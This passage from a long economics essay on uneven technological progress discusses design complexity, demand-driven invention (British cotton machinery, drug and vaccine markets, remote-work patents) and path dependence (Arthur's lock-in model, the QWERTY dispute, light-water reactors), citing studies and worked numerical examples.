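One physical reason for the gap is size. Making a transistor smaller also makes it faster, cheaper and more power-efficient, so chip designers could repeat one basic improvement for decades. Aircraft designers can't do the same, because passengers don't get smaller. Some technologies instead gain from getting bigger. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) cites an estimate that doubling the size of a blast furnace reduces its cost by about 40%. But ten doublings would make a furnace about a thousand times as large, and long before that the builders would run out of ore, customers or ground that could bear the weight.

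Another reason is how strongly the parts of a device affect one another. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, modelled a technology as a set of parts, each with its own cost. An inventor picks a part at random and tries a new version of it, which also changes the costs of the parts that depend on it. The inventor keeps the change only if the total cost of all the affected parts goes down. If each change affects d parts, counting the one the inventor picked, then after many attempts

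cost ∝ m<sup>−1/(γd)</sup>

where m is the number of attempts and γ measures how hard it is to find a better version of a single part. Suppose γ is 1 and inventors make a thousand times as many attempts as before. If d is 1, the cost falls to a thousandth. If d is 3, it falls only to a tenth, because a change that helps one part often harms another. The total number of parts makes no difference to this long-run rate. When some parts have more connections than others, the part that is hardest to improve eventually accounts for most of the cost and holds back the whole device.

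Basnet and Magee tested this idea in 27 technologies. No one has mapped how the parts of every device interact, so they searched the 100 most-cited patents in each field for six words that tend to appear where an inventor describes parts interfering with each other, such as "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome". Aircraft patents had the most of these words relative to the length of the text, and CT scanner patents the fewest. Fields with fewer of them improved faster, with a correlation of 0.56 between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count. That would account for about 31% of the variation in rates. A word count is a crude measure of how parts interact, and Basnet and Magee had to leave out genome sequencing because chemical formulas distorted its count. Still, the correlation was positive in all 20 random subsets of 14 fields.

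There is a good engineering reason to expect the same result. Chips handle information at very low power, so designers can isolate components from one another. Machines that carry a lot of power need closely matched parts to transmit it efficiently, and their waste heat and other side effects are also strong. Weight limits often force one part to do several jobs. All of this applies to aircraft engines, which is one reason to be cautious about blaming aviation's slow progress on airlines and governments alone.

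The model of interacting parts contains no buyers, regulators or fashions, yet it still produces some technologies that improve quickly and others that barely improve. Uneven progress alone is therefore not evidence of social causes. Society can still matter, because someone has to pay for the attempts. With γ at 1, a hundredfold increase in attempts cuts the cost of a device with d = 1 by a factor of a hundred, and a device with d = 3 can match that reduction with a millionfold increase. Physics and design affect how much each attempt achieves, while demand, rules and past choices affect how many attempts people make and on what. Luck also matters. In simulations of designs with a few parts that are hard to improve, two runs of the same design can have very different costs for long periods, depending on when someone happens to improve one of those parts.

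Singh and colleagues offer some evidence against a large role for research effort. The number of patents in a field, their rough measure of effort, explained only about 2% of the variation in predicted rates. Their fifth-largest field, network software, was the fastest, while the sixth-largest, enzyme reactions, improved by 5.6% a year. They conclude that a field gains much more from ideas developed elsewhere than from its own effort. The measure weakens this result, because patent counts depend on how broadly officials draw each class. The centrality score also corrects for the size of a patent's main class, which may remove part of the link between effort and progress. People may also put more effort into a field because it is both valuable and difficult, as medicine is. Money could then speed up progress in every field without the best-funded fields being the fastest.

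Coal, nuclear power and solar panels show how hard it is to separate the causes of uneven progress. All three supply electricity, so general demand for electricity cannot explain why their costs moved in different directions. Physics helps to explain it, since manufacturers can mass-produce solar modules, while coal has to be mined where it is found. But the three also had different customers and different rules. Solar cells were first put to practical use in 1958, on the satellite Vanguard I. Few buyers on the ground would have paid the 1956 price of about $1,900 per watt of capacity (in 2013 dollars), which had fallen to $0.82 by 2013.

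Better evidence would come from events that change demand or rules but not the physics. If a new tax, a ban or a large government order changed how fast a technology improved, compared with similar unaffected technologies, then society was influencing its progress. If the rate hardly changed, design and physics would be the better explanation. To test for the influence of history, a researcher would need to compare rival designs for the same job and see whether a neglected one caught up once it received similar investment.

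Long trends are poor evidence of whether production or scientific progress lowers costs, because production and time usually rise together. Engineers have often found that costs fall by about 20% each time cumulative production doubles. If it doubles every three years, costs fall by about 7% a year, which is the same pattern we would see if steady scientific progress had caused the whole decline. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that forecasts based on production are only slightly more accurate than forecasts based on time.

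The Second World War makes it somewhat easier to separate the effect of demand on costs from the effect of costs on demand, because governments ordered weapons to fight the war, not because weapons had become cheap. François Lafond and co-authors studied the costs of American military products in those years. According to Singh and colleagues' summary, growing production experience and a separate time trend contributed about equally to the fall in costs. Demand therefore played a substantial part in lowering costs, though a factory that learns to build a given bomber with less labour has not necessarily invented anything.

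## How does demand steer invention?

In the theory of directed technical change, demand steers invention by changing which new designs are most profitable. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) gives a formal model of this.

Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, applied the model to an industry whose mills spin both Indian and American cotton, with different machines for each. An engineering firm pays a fixed sum to design a machine, patents it and sells it to the mills for more than it costs to make. Mills will pay more for the machine if the resulting cloth fetches a high price, and they will buy more machines if they have more cotton to process. If V is the value of a new design, then

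V<sub>I</sub>/V<sub>A</sub> = (p<sub>I</sub>/p<sub>A</sub>)<sup>1/α</sup> × Z<sub>I</sub>/Z<sub>A</sub>

The subscripts stand for Indian and American cotton, p is the price of the cloth, and Z is the quantity of raw cotton. The share α of the cloth's price pays for cotton, and the rest for machines. Acemoglu calls the influence of p the price effect, which draws inventors towards scarce goods because they are expensive. The influence of Z is the market size effect, which draws inventors towards whatever is plentiful.

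Suppose the supply of Indian cotton doubles. Mills have twice as much of it to process, but the cloth made from it becomes cheaper. How much cheaper depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two cottons: the higher it is, the less the price falls. Putting quantities in place of prices, and writing N for the number of machine designs that already exist for each cotton, makes V<sub>I</sub>/V<sub>A</sub> proportional to

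(N<sub>I</sub>/N<sub>A</sub>)<sup>−1/σ</sup> × (Z<sub>I</sub>/Z<sub>A</sub>)<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>

Engineers keep adding designs to the better-paid field until it no longer pays better. At that point N<sub>I</sub>/N<sub>A</sub> is proportional to (Z<sub>I</sub>/Z<sub>A</sub>)<sup>σ−1</sup>. The table shows the results when the supply of Indian cotton doubles and the supply of American cotton stays the same. All figures are relative to American cotton, and 1 means no change.

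| σ | Price effect | Market size effect | Value of a new Indian-cotton design, at first | Number of Indian-cotton designs, in the end | Price of raw Indian cotton, in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 2 | 1.59 | 4 | 2 |

When σ is below 1, the price effect is stronger than the market size effect, and engineers turn to American cotton, which has become the scarcer of the two. This is roughly the case Hicks had in mind. When σ is above 1, the market size effect is stronger, and engineers turn to Indian cotton. When σ is above 2, Indian cotton ends up more expensive than before, even though there is twice as much of it, because the new machines have made it so much more useful.

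The exponent on N is negative, so a new design is worth more in a field that has fallen behind. If one cotton has half as many designs as the other, a new design for it is worth four times as much when σ is 0.5, but only 1.4 times as much when σ is 2. Inventors therefore have the strongest incentive to work on a lagging technology when producers cannot easily replace it, which is also when the lag would hold the economy back most. This assumes that a new design costs the same however many came before it. If earlier designs make later ones easier, the leading field may pull further ahead instead.

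### Sales, needs and scientific opportunity

Economists were arguing about demand's role in invention long before this model existed. Schmookler compared patents with investment and found that they rose and fell together over long periods, with investment usually recovering first after a slump. He titled two of his chapters "The amount of invention is governed by the extent of ..." as Acemoglu and Linn (2004) point out in *Market Size in Innovation*.

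In 1979 David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg reviewed the studies that had followed Schmookler's and objected that "demand" had come to mean almost anything, including human needs in general and whatever had motivated the inventor. Economists use the word more narrowly, for the amounts that buyers would purchase at each possible price. Suppose a new process halves the cost of steel, and sales double because steel is cheaper. Buyers would have bought as much before at that price, so demand has not changed, and the new process caused the increase in sales. Someone who looked only at sales and patents would see both rising and might credit demand. Mowery and Rosenberg therefore required evidence that demand itself had shifted.

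They also complained that these studies ignored scientific opportunity. Demand cannot explain, for example, why the first effective antibiotic against tuberculosis came only in the 1940s, because people had wanted a cure for centuries and would have paid a great deal for one.

van den Ende and Dolfsma (2002), in *Technology Push, Demand Pull And The Shaping Of Technological Paradigms*, applied a stricter test to the history of computing. For each new machine, they asked whether its users would have adopted it earlier if someone had offered it to them. If they would have, the demand was already there, and new knowledge explains the timing. If they would not have, something about the users must have changed.

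By this test, demand led the development of computing from 1900 to 1960. The evidence comes mostly from the Netherlands, where engineers had to predict how new dams would change the tides. Before the country closed off the Zuiderzee in 1932, a team under the physicist H. A. Lorentz worked on the problem for eight years, including months of calculating by hand. Lorentz rejected a scale model as too expensive. Later projects covered more complicated stretches of water, and politicians and town councils wanted to compare more plans in more detail. Engineers then built scale models and electrical analogue computers, and in 1956 they began to use a digital one. They wanted these tools because they had far more to calculate, even though none was much better value than the methods already in use.

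The Dutch statistics office had a similar experience with punched-card machines. It acquired its first in 1916 and had about 60 by 1950, as the government asked for ever more figures. In 1925, the annual rent for a tabulating machine was about one and a half times an operator's annual salary; in 1957, it was four times. The machines had become faster and more versatile, but van den Ende and Dolfsma think the machines' productivity rose only slightly more than their cost.

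After 1960, transistors and then chips made computers much cheaper and more reliable. Van den Ende and Dolfsma argue that earlier users would gladly have bought such machines, so new knowledge, rather than demand, drove the change. They conclude the same about the 1990s, when computers and telecommunications merged, because people would have used email and the web sooner if they could.

Van den Ende and Dolfsma's conclusion about the 1990s is less convincing. Engineers had worked out much of the necessary networking by the 1970s, so new knowledge cannot explain the whole delay. They themselves mention the end of the cold war and the office networks that firms had installed mainly to update their software. The test also depends on guessing what people would have bought decades earlier. Nordhaus dates the rapid improvement of computing from about 1940, some twenty years before much of it reached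 the Dutch offices.

Even so, the history shows that demand and knowledge can affect invention in different ways. For sixty years, growing demand led to a series of new kinds of calculating machine without making calculation much cheaper. The cost fell steeply when solid-state physics gave engineers a technology they could keep improving.

### Drugs and vaccines

In the market for medicines, it is hard to find a change in demand that the technology itself did not cause, because a good new drug creates its own sales. Acemoglu and Linn found one in the American baby boom. As the large generation born after the Second World War aged, the market for drugs that young people use shrank relative to the market for drugs that the middle-aged use, a shift that drug research did not cause.

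They sorted drugs into 33 categories and used surveys from 1996 to 1998 to estimate the share of its income each age group spent on each category. They held these shares fixed and calculated how each category's potential market had changed since 1970 as each age group's size and income changed. Suppose people aged 30 to 60 spend 1% of their income on a type of drug and everyone else spends 0.2%. If the 30-to-60 group's share of national income rises from 40% to 50%, the potential market grows by about 15% relative to national income.

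Acemoglu and Linn compared these changes with their records of 5,374 prescription drugs approved in the United States from 1970 to 2000. A 1% increase in the size of the potential market led to about 6% more new drugs. Many of these were generics, but approvals of non-generic drugs also rose by about 4%, and approvals of drugs with an active ingredient new to the American market rose by 4% to 6%.

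These effects look implausibly large because they are measured against the potential market. If they held over the whole range, the 15% increase in the example would raise approvals of non-generic drugs by more than three-quarters. But spending per person had also risen in the categories that gained from ageing, and a 1% increase in the potential market went with an increase of about 4% in the actual market. So a 10% larger actual market meant roughly 10% more new drugs, as the simple theory predicts. Acemoglu and Linn acknowledge that the additional drugs may have been less useful than average, so the benefit to patients may have grown less than the number of drugs.

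Drug approvals responded mainly to the size of the market at the time, and approvals of drugs with new ingredients also responded to its size five years later. Since a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval, firms seem to have acted on population forecasts 10 to 20 years ahead. They had good reason not to start even earlier, because a rival could overtake a drug launched long before its market had grown.

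Governments can change demand much faster than ageing does. In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, Finkelstein (2004) studied three American policies that made vaccines more profitable. In 1986 a public fund took over most of the risk of lawsuits over several childhood vaccines. In 1991 the health authorities recommended that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to pay for flu shots. The policies covered six diseases, and Finkelstein compared these with other diseases for which firms were testing vaccines, 32 in all.

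The number of new clinical trials for the six diseases rose to about 2.5 times what it would otherwise have been. The increase began about a year after each policy and continued through 1999, when the data end. Finkelstein estimates that each extra dollar of expected yearly sales of a vaccine led firms to invest another six cents a year in it.

But she found no increase in animal trials or in successful patent applications, which come earlier in the process. Her data on animal trials were poor, and firms patent relatively little of their basic vaccine research, so she could have missed an effect. However, another study had a similar result. Medicare began to cover prescription drugs in 2006, which suddenly enlarged the market for medicines that older people take. Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, in *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, found no effect on biomedical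 research over the following decade.

Larger markets therefore seem to encourage companies to turn existing science into products more than they encourage scientists to take up new subjects. This is a little surprising given how many drugs with new ingredients Acemoglu and Linn found. But a company can often make a new compound from science that others published years before, and universities and public funders, which do or fund much of the basic research, have less reason to follow sales. If basic research ignores demand, the effect of demand should fade in a field once firms have used up the available science.

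### Cotton, energy and working from home

The American Civil War provided a test of the cotton example across a whole industry. In 1860 Britain bought 77% of its raw cotton from the United States and 17% from India. When the Union navy blockaded the southern ports in 1861, British mills had to use far more Indian cotton, which was hard to process. Its seeds were small and clung to the fibre, and American gins (machines that remove seeds) cut the fibres to pieces. Dealers also added dirt and salt water on the way to port to increase the weight.

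Hanlon collected British patents from 1855 to 1876 in 22 classes of machinery for preparing and spinning cotton. Three dealt with the main difficulties of Indian cotton: gins, machines for opening the compressed fibres, and devices for removing dirt. Before the American Civil War, these three classes accounted for 4% to 6% of the patents. Their share rose above 15% during the war, peaked in 1863, and was back at 6% by 1867. The regression estimates imply that the war about tripled the number of patents in the three classes. The increase was at least as large among patents that the owners later paid to renew, although this estimate is less certain.

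The new machines reduced waste. Hanlon estimates that the mills lost 22% of the weight of Indian cotton as waste in 1862, and 15.5% to 17.9% in the years 1866 to 1868. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker that had sold no gins before the war, went through four designs in four years.

All this happened while the industry was in a deep depression, with output down by as much as half. Engineers responded to where the mills were spending their money and where they expected the mills to spend it later. Many people in Britain doubted that the American South could grow as much cotton without slavery, so they expected the change to last. If invention simply followed an industry's sales, as a crude reading of Schmookler would suggest, patents for preparing cotton should have fallen.

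Prices also behaved as the model predicts for a high elasticity of substitution. When Indian cotton suddenly became more plentiful, its price at first fell relative to American cotton, as one would expect. That relative price recovered from late 1862 and stayed at or above its pre-war level until 1874, although Indian cotton remained much more abundant than before. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but the quantities were too small to interest machine makers, and their relative prices stayed low. This makes it much less likely that a general effect of the war caused the recovery in the price of Indian cotton.

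Energy is one example of the price effect. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, analysed American energy patents from 1970 to 1994, a period that included two oil crises. He found that higher energy prices led to more inventions for saving or replacing fuel. He also used citations between patents to measure how useful the existing knowledge in each field was. Both prices and knowledge strongly affected invention, and leaving out knowledge made the effect of prices look smaller than it was. This partly answers Mowery and Rosenberg, since Popp measured scientific opportunity alongside demand.

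Higher energy prices can also change which feature of a product engineers improve. Acemoglu and Linn cite a study of air conditioners sold by the American retailer Sears. Between 1960 and 1980, the typical model became much cheaper but hardly more efficient. In the following decade, after energy prices rose, its cost changed little but it became much more efficient.

Inventors in the cotton industry turned to the input that had become plentiful, while those working on energy tried to save the input that had become scarce. The model can account for both cases, since mills could switch between cottons fairly easily but few machines can run on less energy without being redesigned. Because it can explain either result, however, it makes a firm prediction only if someone has already measured the elasticity of substitution, and such measurements are rough. The model predicts a full recovery in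 the price of Indian cotton only if the elasticity is at least 2. One earlier estimate for Indian and American cotton was 1.96, and Hanlon's own, which he calls imprecise, was above 5.5.

An abundant input can also encourage inventions that have no direct connection with it. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2026) make this argument about the electrification of American farms between 1910 and 1950 in *Directed Technical Change*. In their model, a more plentiful input encourages innovation in products that use a lot of it, whether or not the innovations work alongside the input itself. For example, if cheap power made dairy farming more profitable, engineers might have more reason to improve milking machines, and breeders to improve cows.

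The COVID-19 pandemic is the most recent large test of how demand steers invention. According to NBER's *The COVID-19 Pandemic and Innovation in Remote Work Technologies*, people in the United States did about half of all paid work at home in the spring of 2020. The share of full paid workdays at home has stayed above 25% since 2023, about four times the pre-pandemic level. Nobody planned this shift, and advances in video calling did not cause it.

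Davis, Bloom and Codreanu (2026), in *Demand-Driven Technical Change*, searched the text of 5.6 million American patent applications for 49 terms connected with working from home. The share of applications that advanced such technologies rose by about two-thirds within three years of the start of the pandemic, and after five years was still about 50% above its pre-pandemic level. The lasting increase was mostly in telecommunications, especially video conferencing, speech recognition and audio processing. Nearly all of it came from American companies, and little from foreign firms or universities.

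An earlier paper by Bloom, Davis and Zhestkova (2021), *COVID-19 Shifted Patent Applications toward Technologies*, found that the share more than doubled between January and September 2020. The later estimate is smaller, possibly because the researchers searched for different terms, or because a few months' figures are more volatile. Text searches can also count inventions that the pandemic did not prompt, since a lawyer already drafting an application for a better microphone in 2020 had every reason to mention remote meetings. But the increase was concentrated in a few relevant technologies and lasted for years, which suggests that such mentions were not its main cause.

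Cotton patents returned to their old pattern within two years of the end of the war, as American supplies began to recover. Home-working patents stayed high, and so did home working. In both cases inventors followed demand quite closely and within a year or two, which is fast compared with the decades over which drug companies plan.

### Inventing for people who can pay

The size of a market depends on how much people can spend, so a large number of people in need may still be a small market. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, research on a drug depends on the total income of the people who use it. Ten million patients who can each spend $100 a year on a treatment are worth as much to a drug company as a billion patients who can each spend $1.

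Acemoglu and Linn cite Kremer, the economist who modelled population and technology, for the argument that companies do too little research on diseases of poor countries because patients there cannot pay much. Malaria, which is common and serious, is the standard example. A company may find a slightly better drug for high blood pressure far more profitable than a malaria vaccine, even if the vaccine would save many more lives.

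Similar differences appear within rich countries. Xavier Jaravel (2019), in *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations*, studied goods in American shops from 2004 to 2015. Spending by richer households was growing faster, and firms introduced more new products of the kinds those households buy. The extra competition also held down the prices of existing products. As a result, prices rose about two-thirds of a percentage point a year less for high-income households than for low-income ones, a difference of about 7% over eleven years. Many of the new products were probably varieties of food and household goods with little technology in them, but the same incentive applies to more ambitious inventions.

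Governments can make a small market more attractive. The United States did this for rare diseases with the Orphan Drug Act, which offers companies incentives to develop treatments for conditions that affect fewer than 200,000 people. Acemoglu and Linn cite a study that found a relative fall in deaths among people with rare diseases after the act took effect.

For diseases of the poor, Kremer and others proposed that donors promise in advance to buy a vaccine at a good price if someone develops one that meets agreed standards. The donors pay nothing if research fails, and they don't have to guess which laboratory will succeed. But they do have to persuade companies that they will keep their word. Once a company has spent the money to develop a vaccine, a government is tempted to force the price down, and Finkelstein notes that fear of this can discourage investment. A legally binding contract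 reduces that risk.

In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation backed a promise of this kind with $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of fatal pneumonia in children. Under the scheme, manufacturers supplied poor countries on a large scale. But the main vaccines were already close to completion, so the scheme is better evidence about how to get factories built than about how to get a vaccine invented.

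Finkelstein's estimates suggest that getting a new vaccine invented by promising to buy it would be expensive. At six cents of investment per dollar of sales, donors would have to add about $1 billion to expected yearly revenue to get another $60 million a year of research. Her figure comes from improvements to existing American vaccines, and might be quite different for a disease with no vaccine and hardly any paying customers. She also did not find an increase in early-stage research, so a promise to buy may work well when companies know roughly how to make the product, but poorly when the basic science is missing. In that case, donors may do better to pay scientists directly.

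### From the direction of invention to its total

None of these studies shows that demand limits the total amount of invention, because their methods are not designed to measure that. Acemoglu and Linn compare drug categories with one another within each five-year period, so anything that raised or lowered approvals in every category at once does not affect their estimate. Hanlon compares classes of cotton machinery in the same way. Davis and colleagues measure a share of all patent applications, and a share can rise by two-thirds while the total grows, shrinks or stays the same.

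When demand draws researchers into one field, whether other fields lose them depends on whether the total supply of researchers can grow. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, firms pay for research out of general output, so a larger market for one drug leads to more research on it without reducing research on any other. If the supply of trained chemists were fixed, every chemist who moved to heart drugs would leave other work undone. Other fields probably lose less over longer periods, since few people can become chemists in a year but many can in twenty. During the cotton shortage, British patents increased in the preparation and spinning of textiles but not in other fields. The shortage may have produced additional inventions, or it may have drawn engineers away from work they would otherwise have expanded.

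More effort in a field also does not guarantee proportionally faster progress. If returns diminish strongly, moving many researchers to a favoured technology might speed it up only slightly and slow the neglected ones by a similarly small amount.

The evidence on demand partly weakens and partly supports the argument for a singularity. It confirms that buyers strongly influence which technologies advance, and that a technology with few paying customers may be slow to develop however useful it would be. But it also supports the suggestion that costly bottlenecks attract inventors. When dirty cotton held up the mills, engineers began working on the problem within a year and had reduced the waste by 19% to 30% by the late 1860s. How far inventors get depends on whether they know enough to remove the bottleneck and whether anyone forbids them to try.

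## When do early choices fix the path of a technology?

Demand for faster travel can explain why engineers built cars, but not why most cars came to burn petrol. In the 1890s, steam engines, electric motors and petrol engines could all drive a car, and most buyers probably cared more about the journey than the engine. When several designs can do the same job, the one that gets ahead first may win, even if it got ahead for a trivial reason.

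According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, Alfred Marshall suggested in 1890 that if several firms each became more efficient as they grew, the market would go to whichever started well, but he couldn't say which firm that would be. In the 1980s, the economist W. Brian Arthur found a way to study the question by treating market growth as a process that chance events can push one way or another.

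### Arthur's model

Arthur set out his model in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and published it in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and each chooses whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B.

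Suppose some people value technology A at 10 and technology B at 6, while others value A at 6 and B at 10. Suppose also that each purchase of a technology adds 1 to its value for everyone who buys later. This might happen because manufacturers learn from experience, or because users benefit from each other's choices. A railway, for example, gains from using the same track gauge as the lines it connects with, as the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* points out.

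At first, each buyer chooses whichever technology they prefer, A or B. But if A happens to attract more of the early buyers, it becomes more valuable, and once it leads by more than four buyers, even people who prefer B are better off choosing A. Every later buyer then chooses A, which increases its lead.

| A's lead over B | Extra value of A to people who prefer A | Extra value of A to people who prefer B | Chance that A takes the market |
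|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −4 | 50% |
| 2 | 6 | −2 | 70% |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 90% |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 100% |
| 20 | 24 | 16 | 100% |

The last column assumes that buyers who find the two technologies equally valuable stick with their natural preference. Until lock-in, each new buyer is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one, so the lead follows a random walk. Lock-in takes 25 buyers on average. An observer who knew every buyer's preference, but not the order in which they would arrive, could predict that one technology would take over but not which one. Arthur calls whatever determines the order "small events", meaning anything too minor for the observer's model to include.

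How much these events matter depends on how strong the feedback is compared with people's preferences. If each earlier buyer added only 0.1 to a technology's value, it would need a lead of more than 40 buyers to win everyone over, which would take about 1,700 buyers on average. The technology most buyers prefer would also be much more likely to win. If 60% of buyers prefer A, B has a 12% chance of winning with the strong feedback in the table, but only about a one in 17 million chance with the weaker feedback.

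Some technologies get worse as they spread. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive because builders tend to use the best dam sites first. When rival technologies both get worse with use, buyers turn to the less-used one, and Arthur shows that the market settles into a predictable split regardless of the order in which buyers choose. Rivals can also coexist if their improvements level off or if users' needs continue to differ. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine, the ring and the mule, shared the market until the 1920s. The ring was more efficient but worked well only with certain grades of cotton, and mills had access to different grades.

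Lock-in is not necessarily a mistake. In the example in the table, buyers as a group do equally well whichever technology wins. After about eight purchases, even buyers whose favourite loses get more from one shared technology than from an even split.

Early choices can leave buyers much worse off when the technology they pass over has more room to improve. Suppose all buyers initially value A at 10 and B at 6. Each purchase of A adds 1 to its value, while each purchase of B would add 3 to B's. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever tries B. The 101st buyer gets a technology worth 110, but B would have been worth 306 if the first 100 had chosen it. This can happen without any accident, even though each buyer sensibly chooses the technology worth more at the time. B fails because its first few buyers would have had to accept a loss for the benefit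 of later ones.

A government that wants to rescue B has to offer buyers more than A's current advantage. When A leads by 20 in the table, a subsidy of 10 has no effect. A subsidy of 25 brings every new buyer to B, and after 25 purchases B leads by five. The government can then stop paying, and B will still take the rest of the market. This makes it hard to keep two such technologies in balance. Arthur gives the example of road and rail freight, where a small subsidy may fail to revive whichever has fallen behind, and a large subsidy may drive out the other.

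He left out some features of real markets that make lock-in less likely. For instance, nobody in the model owns a technology. In a real market, the owner of B could sell it below cost at first to build up a base of users, then recover the money later. Expectations, however, can make lock-in more likely. If people expect A to win, they have a reason to buy it now, which can make their prediction come true.

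### The QWERTY dispute

Economists argued about lock-in mainly through the history of the typewriter. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) begins with Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its type bars, the metal arms that carried the letters, jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the problem, and mechanics at the arms maker Remington made the final changes in 1873. The machine sold poorly, and Americans owned only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s. By then rival inventors had built machines without type bars, and some had a more sensible keyboard, with a home row of ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words.

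Even so, the industry was settling on QWERTY by the mid-1890s. David attributes this to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's layout from the beginning. He thinks three conditions then produced lock-in. First, a typist's skill was useful only on a machine with the layout they had learned. Second, as more typists learned QWERTY, QWERTY machines became more useful to employers, and as employers bought more of those machines, learning QWERTY became more useful to typists. Third, typists found it hard to change their habits, while manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so manufacturers switched to the layout typists knew. David concluded that competition had led the industry to settle too early on "the wrong system".

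His evidence that it was wrong came from a keyboard that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented in the 1930s. In US Navy experiments in the 1940s, typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard apparently gained enough speed to repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. *Typing Errors*, their 1996 article in Reason, describes a Navy study in which 14 typists trained on the Dvorak keyboard for 83 hours. Their speed rose by 75%, from 32 to 56 words a minute, while another 18 typists who retrained on QWERTY improved by 28%.

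But the report measured the two groups differently. It compared the first and last tests of the Dvorak typists, but for the QWERTY typists it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. This made the QWERTY typists look faster at the start and slower at the end than they were. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the averaging at the start alone cut the QWERTY typists' measured improvement by almost half. The report also did not explain how the Navy chose the typists. Dvorak owned the patent on his keyboard and was the Navy's top expert on time and motion studies. An office-machine specialist later reported that Dvorak had run the experiment himself.

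The Dvorak keyboard may still be slightly better than QWERTY. West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, tested eight experienced QWERTY typists on common pairs of letters and found Dvorak 4% faster. If the same were true of ordinary typing, and retraining took 83 hours, a typist would need about 2,200 hours of typing, or three years at two hours a day, to recover the time spent retraining. Most people who already type would therefore sensibly stay with QWERTY. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, argues that the layout was never a historical accident, because QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as the French AZERTY, were efficient solutions to the technical problems and users' needs of their time.

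Liebowitz and Margolis also argued more generally that a standard much worse than its rival does not last, because somebody can make money by helping people switch. They point out that the operating system DOS replaced CP/M and that Windows then replaced DOS. A 2009 study by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), gives them some experimental support. Hossain and Morgan ran markets in the laboratory and found none in which people stayed with an inferior product. However, laboratory volunteers haven't spent years learning to use one of the products, and those years of learning are much of the reason typists stayed with QWERTY.

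In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) replied that this reasoning was circular. Critics assumed that markets correct costly errors, then treated QWERTY's survival as evidence that it was not one. When technologies become more valuable as more people use them, economic theory gives no reason to expect the best one to win, so he thought the critics should have to prove that it had.

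David also thought that they had defined serious lock-in almost out of existence. By their definition, lock-in is serious only if people are missing a gain that would exceed all the costs of switching. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, answers that rational people would soon leave such a situation, so one would hardly ever observe it. An early choice can still be expensive when switching is not worthwhile, because people have to work around its defects. David's example is the millennium bug, which many programmers had created by storing only the last two digits of a year, and he cited a likely repair bill of $300 billion. Companies usually found it cheaper to repair their old software than to replace it, but they would have needed to do neither if earlier programmers had chosen differently.

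David made the stronger argument about logic, but he had also weakened his claim. In 1985 he called QWERTY the wrong system, and by 1999 he thought it silly to make so much depend on whether it was. The more modest claim that survives is that minor events can decide between designs of similar quality, and that a slightly worse design can then last for more than a century. This is enough to affect the direction of technological change, but a 4% loss of typing speed has little effect on its rate.

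### Reactors built for submarines

David suggested that his critics look at light-water nuclear reactors, where far more money was at stake. These reactors use ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow neutrons, which sustains the chain reaction. Most of the world's nuclear power stations are of this type. In the 1950s engineers were also working on several alternatives, including gas-cooled reactors and reactors that used heavy water (water containing a heavier form of hydrogen).

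Robin Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, traced the success of light water to the US Navy. The Navy wanted compact reactors to power submarines and paid for intensive development of the light-water design, which gave light water a large head start when electricity companies began to order reactors. By the time the alternatives were ready for the market, builders had so much experience with light water that other designs could hardly compete. Cowan notes that light water nevertheless had a reputation as the inferior technology.

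The reactor case meets both of David's 1999 conditions for calling a history path dependent. First, there must have been several workable paths, each of which would have lasted once taken. Second, the choice must have been unintended, or the people who made it must have given little weight to the consequences that matter to later observers. Naval officers had good reasons to choose light water, but little reason to consider what a power station would cost in 1980.

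It is harder to tell whether light water was a bad choice. With national support, Canada developed heavy-water reactors and successfully built its whole nuclear industry on them. Britain backed gas-cooled reactors for decades but suffered long delays and high costs, and it chose light water for the station it began to build at Sizewell in the late 1980s. Neither country could build as many plants as the users of light water did, so both alternatives had less chance to improve. These programmes make it doubtful that more investment in alternatives would have produced a far better reactor, but they cannot rule it out.

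David thought governments should try to keep several options open for longer than impatient buyers would like, until people know more about each of them. This is almost the opposite of picking winners, which critics feared governments would do using the theory of path dependence as an excuse. The drawback of waiting is that users have to do without the benefits of a common standard in the meantime.

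### Petrol, electricity and subsidies

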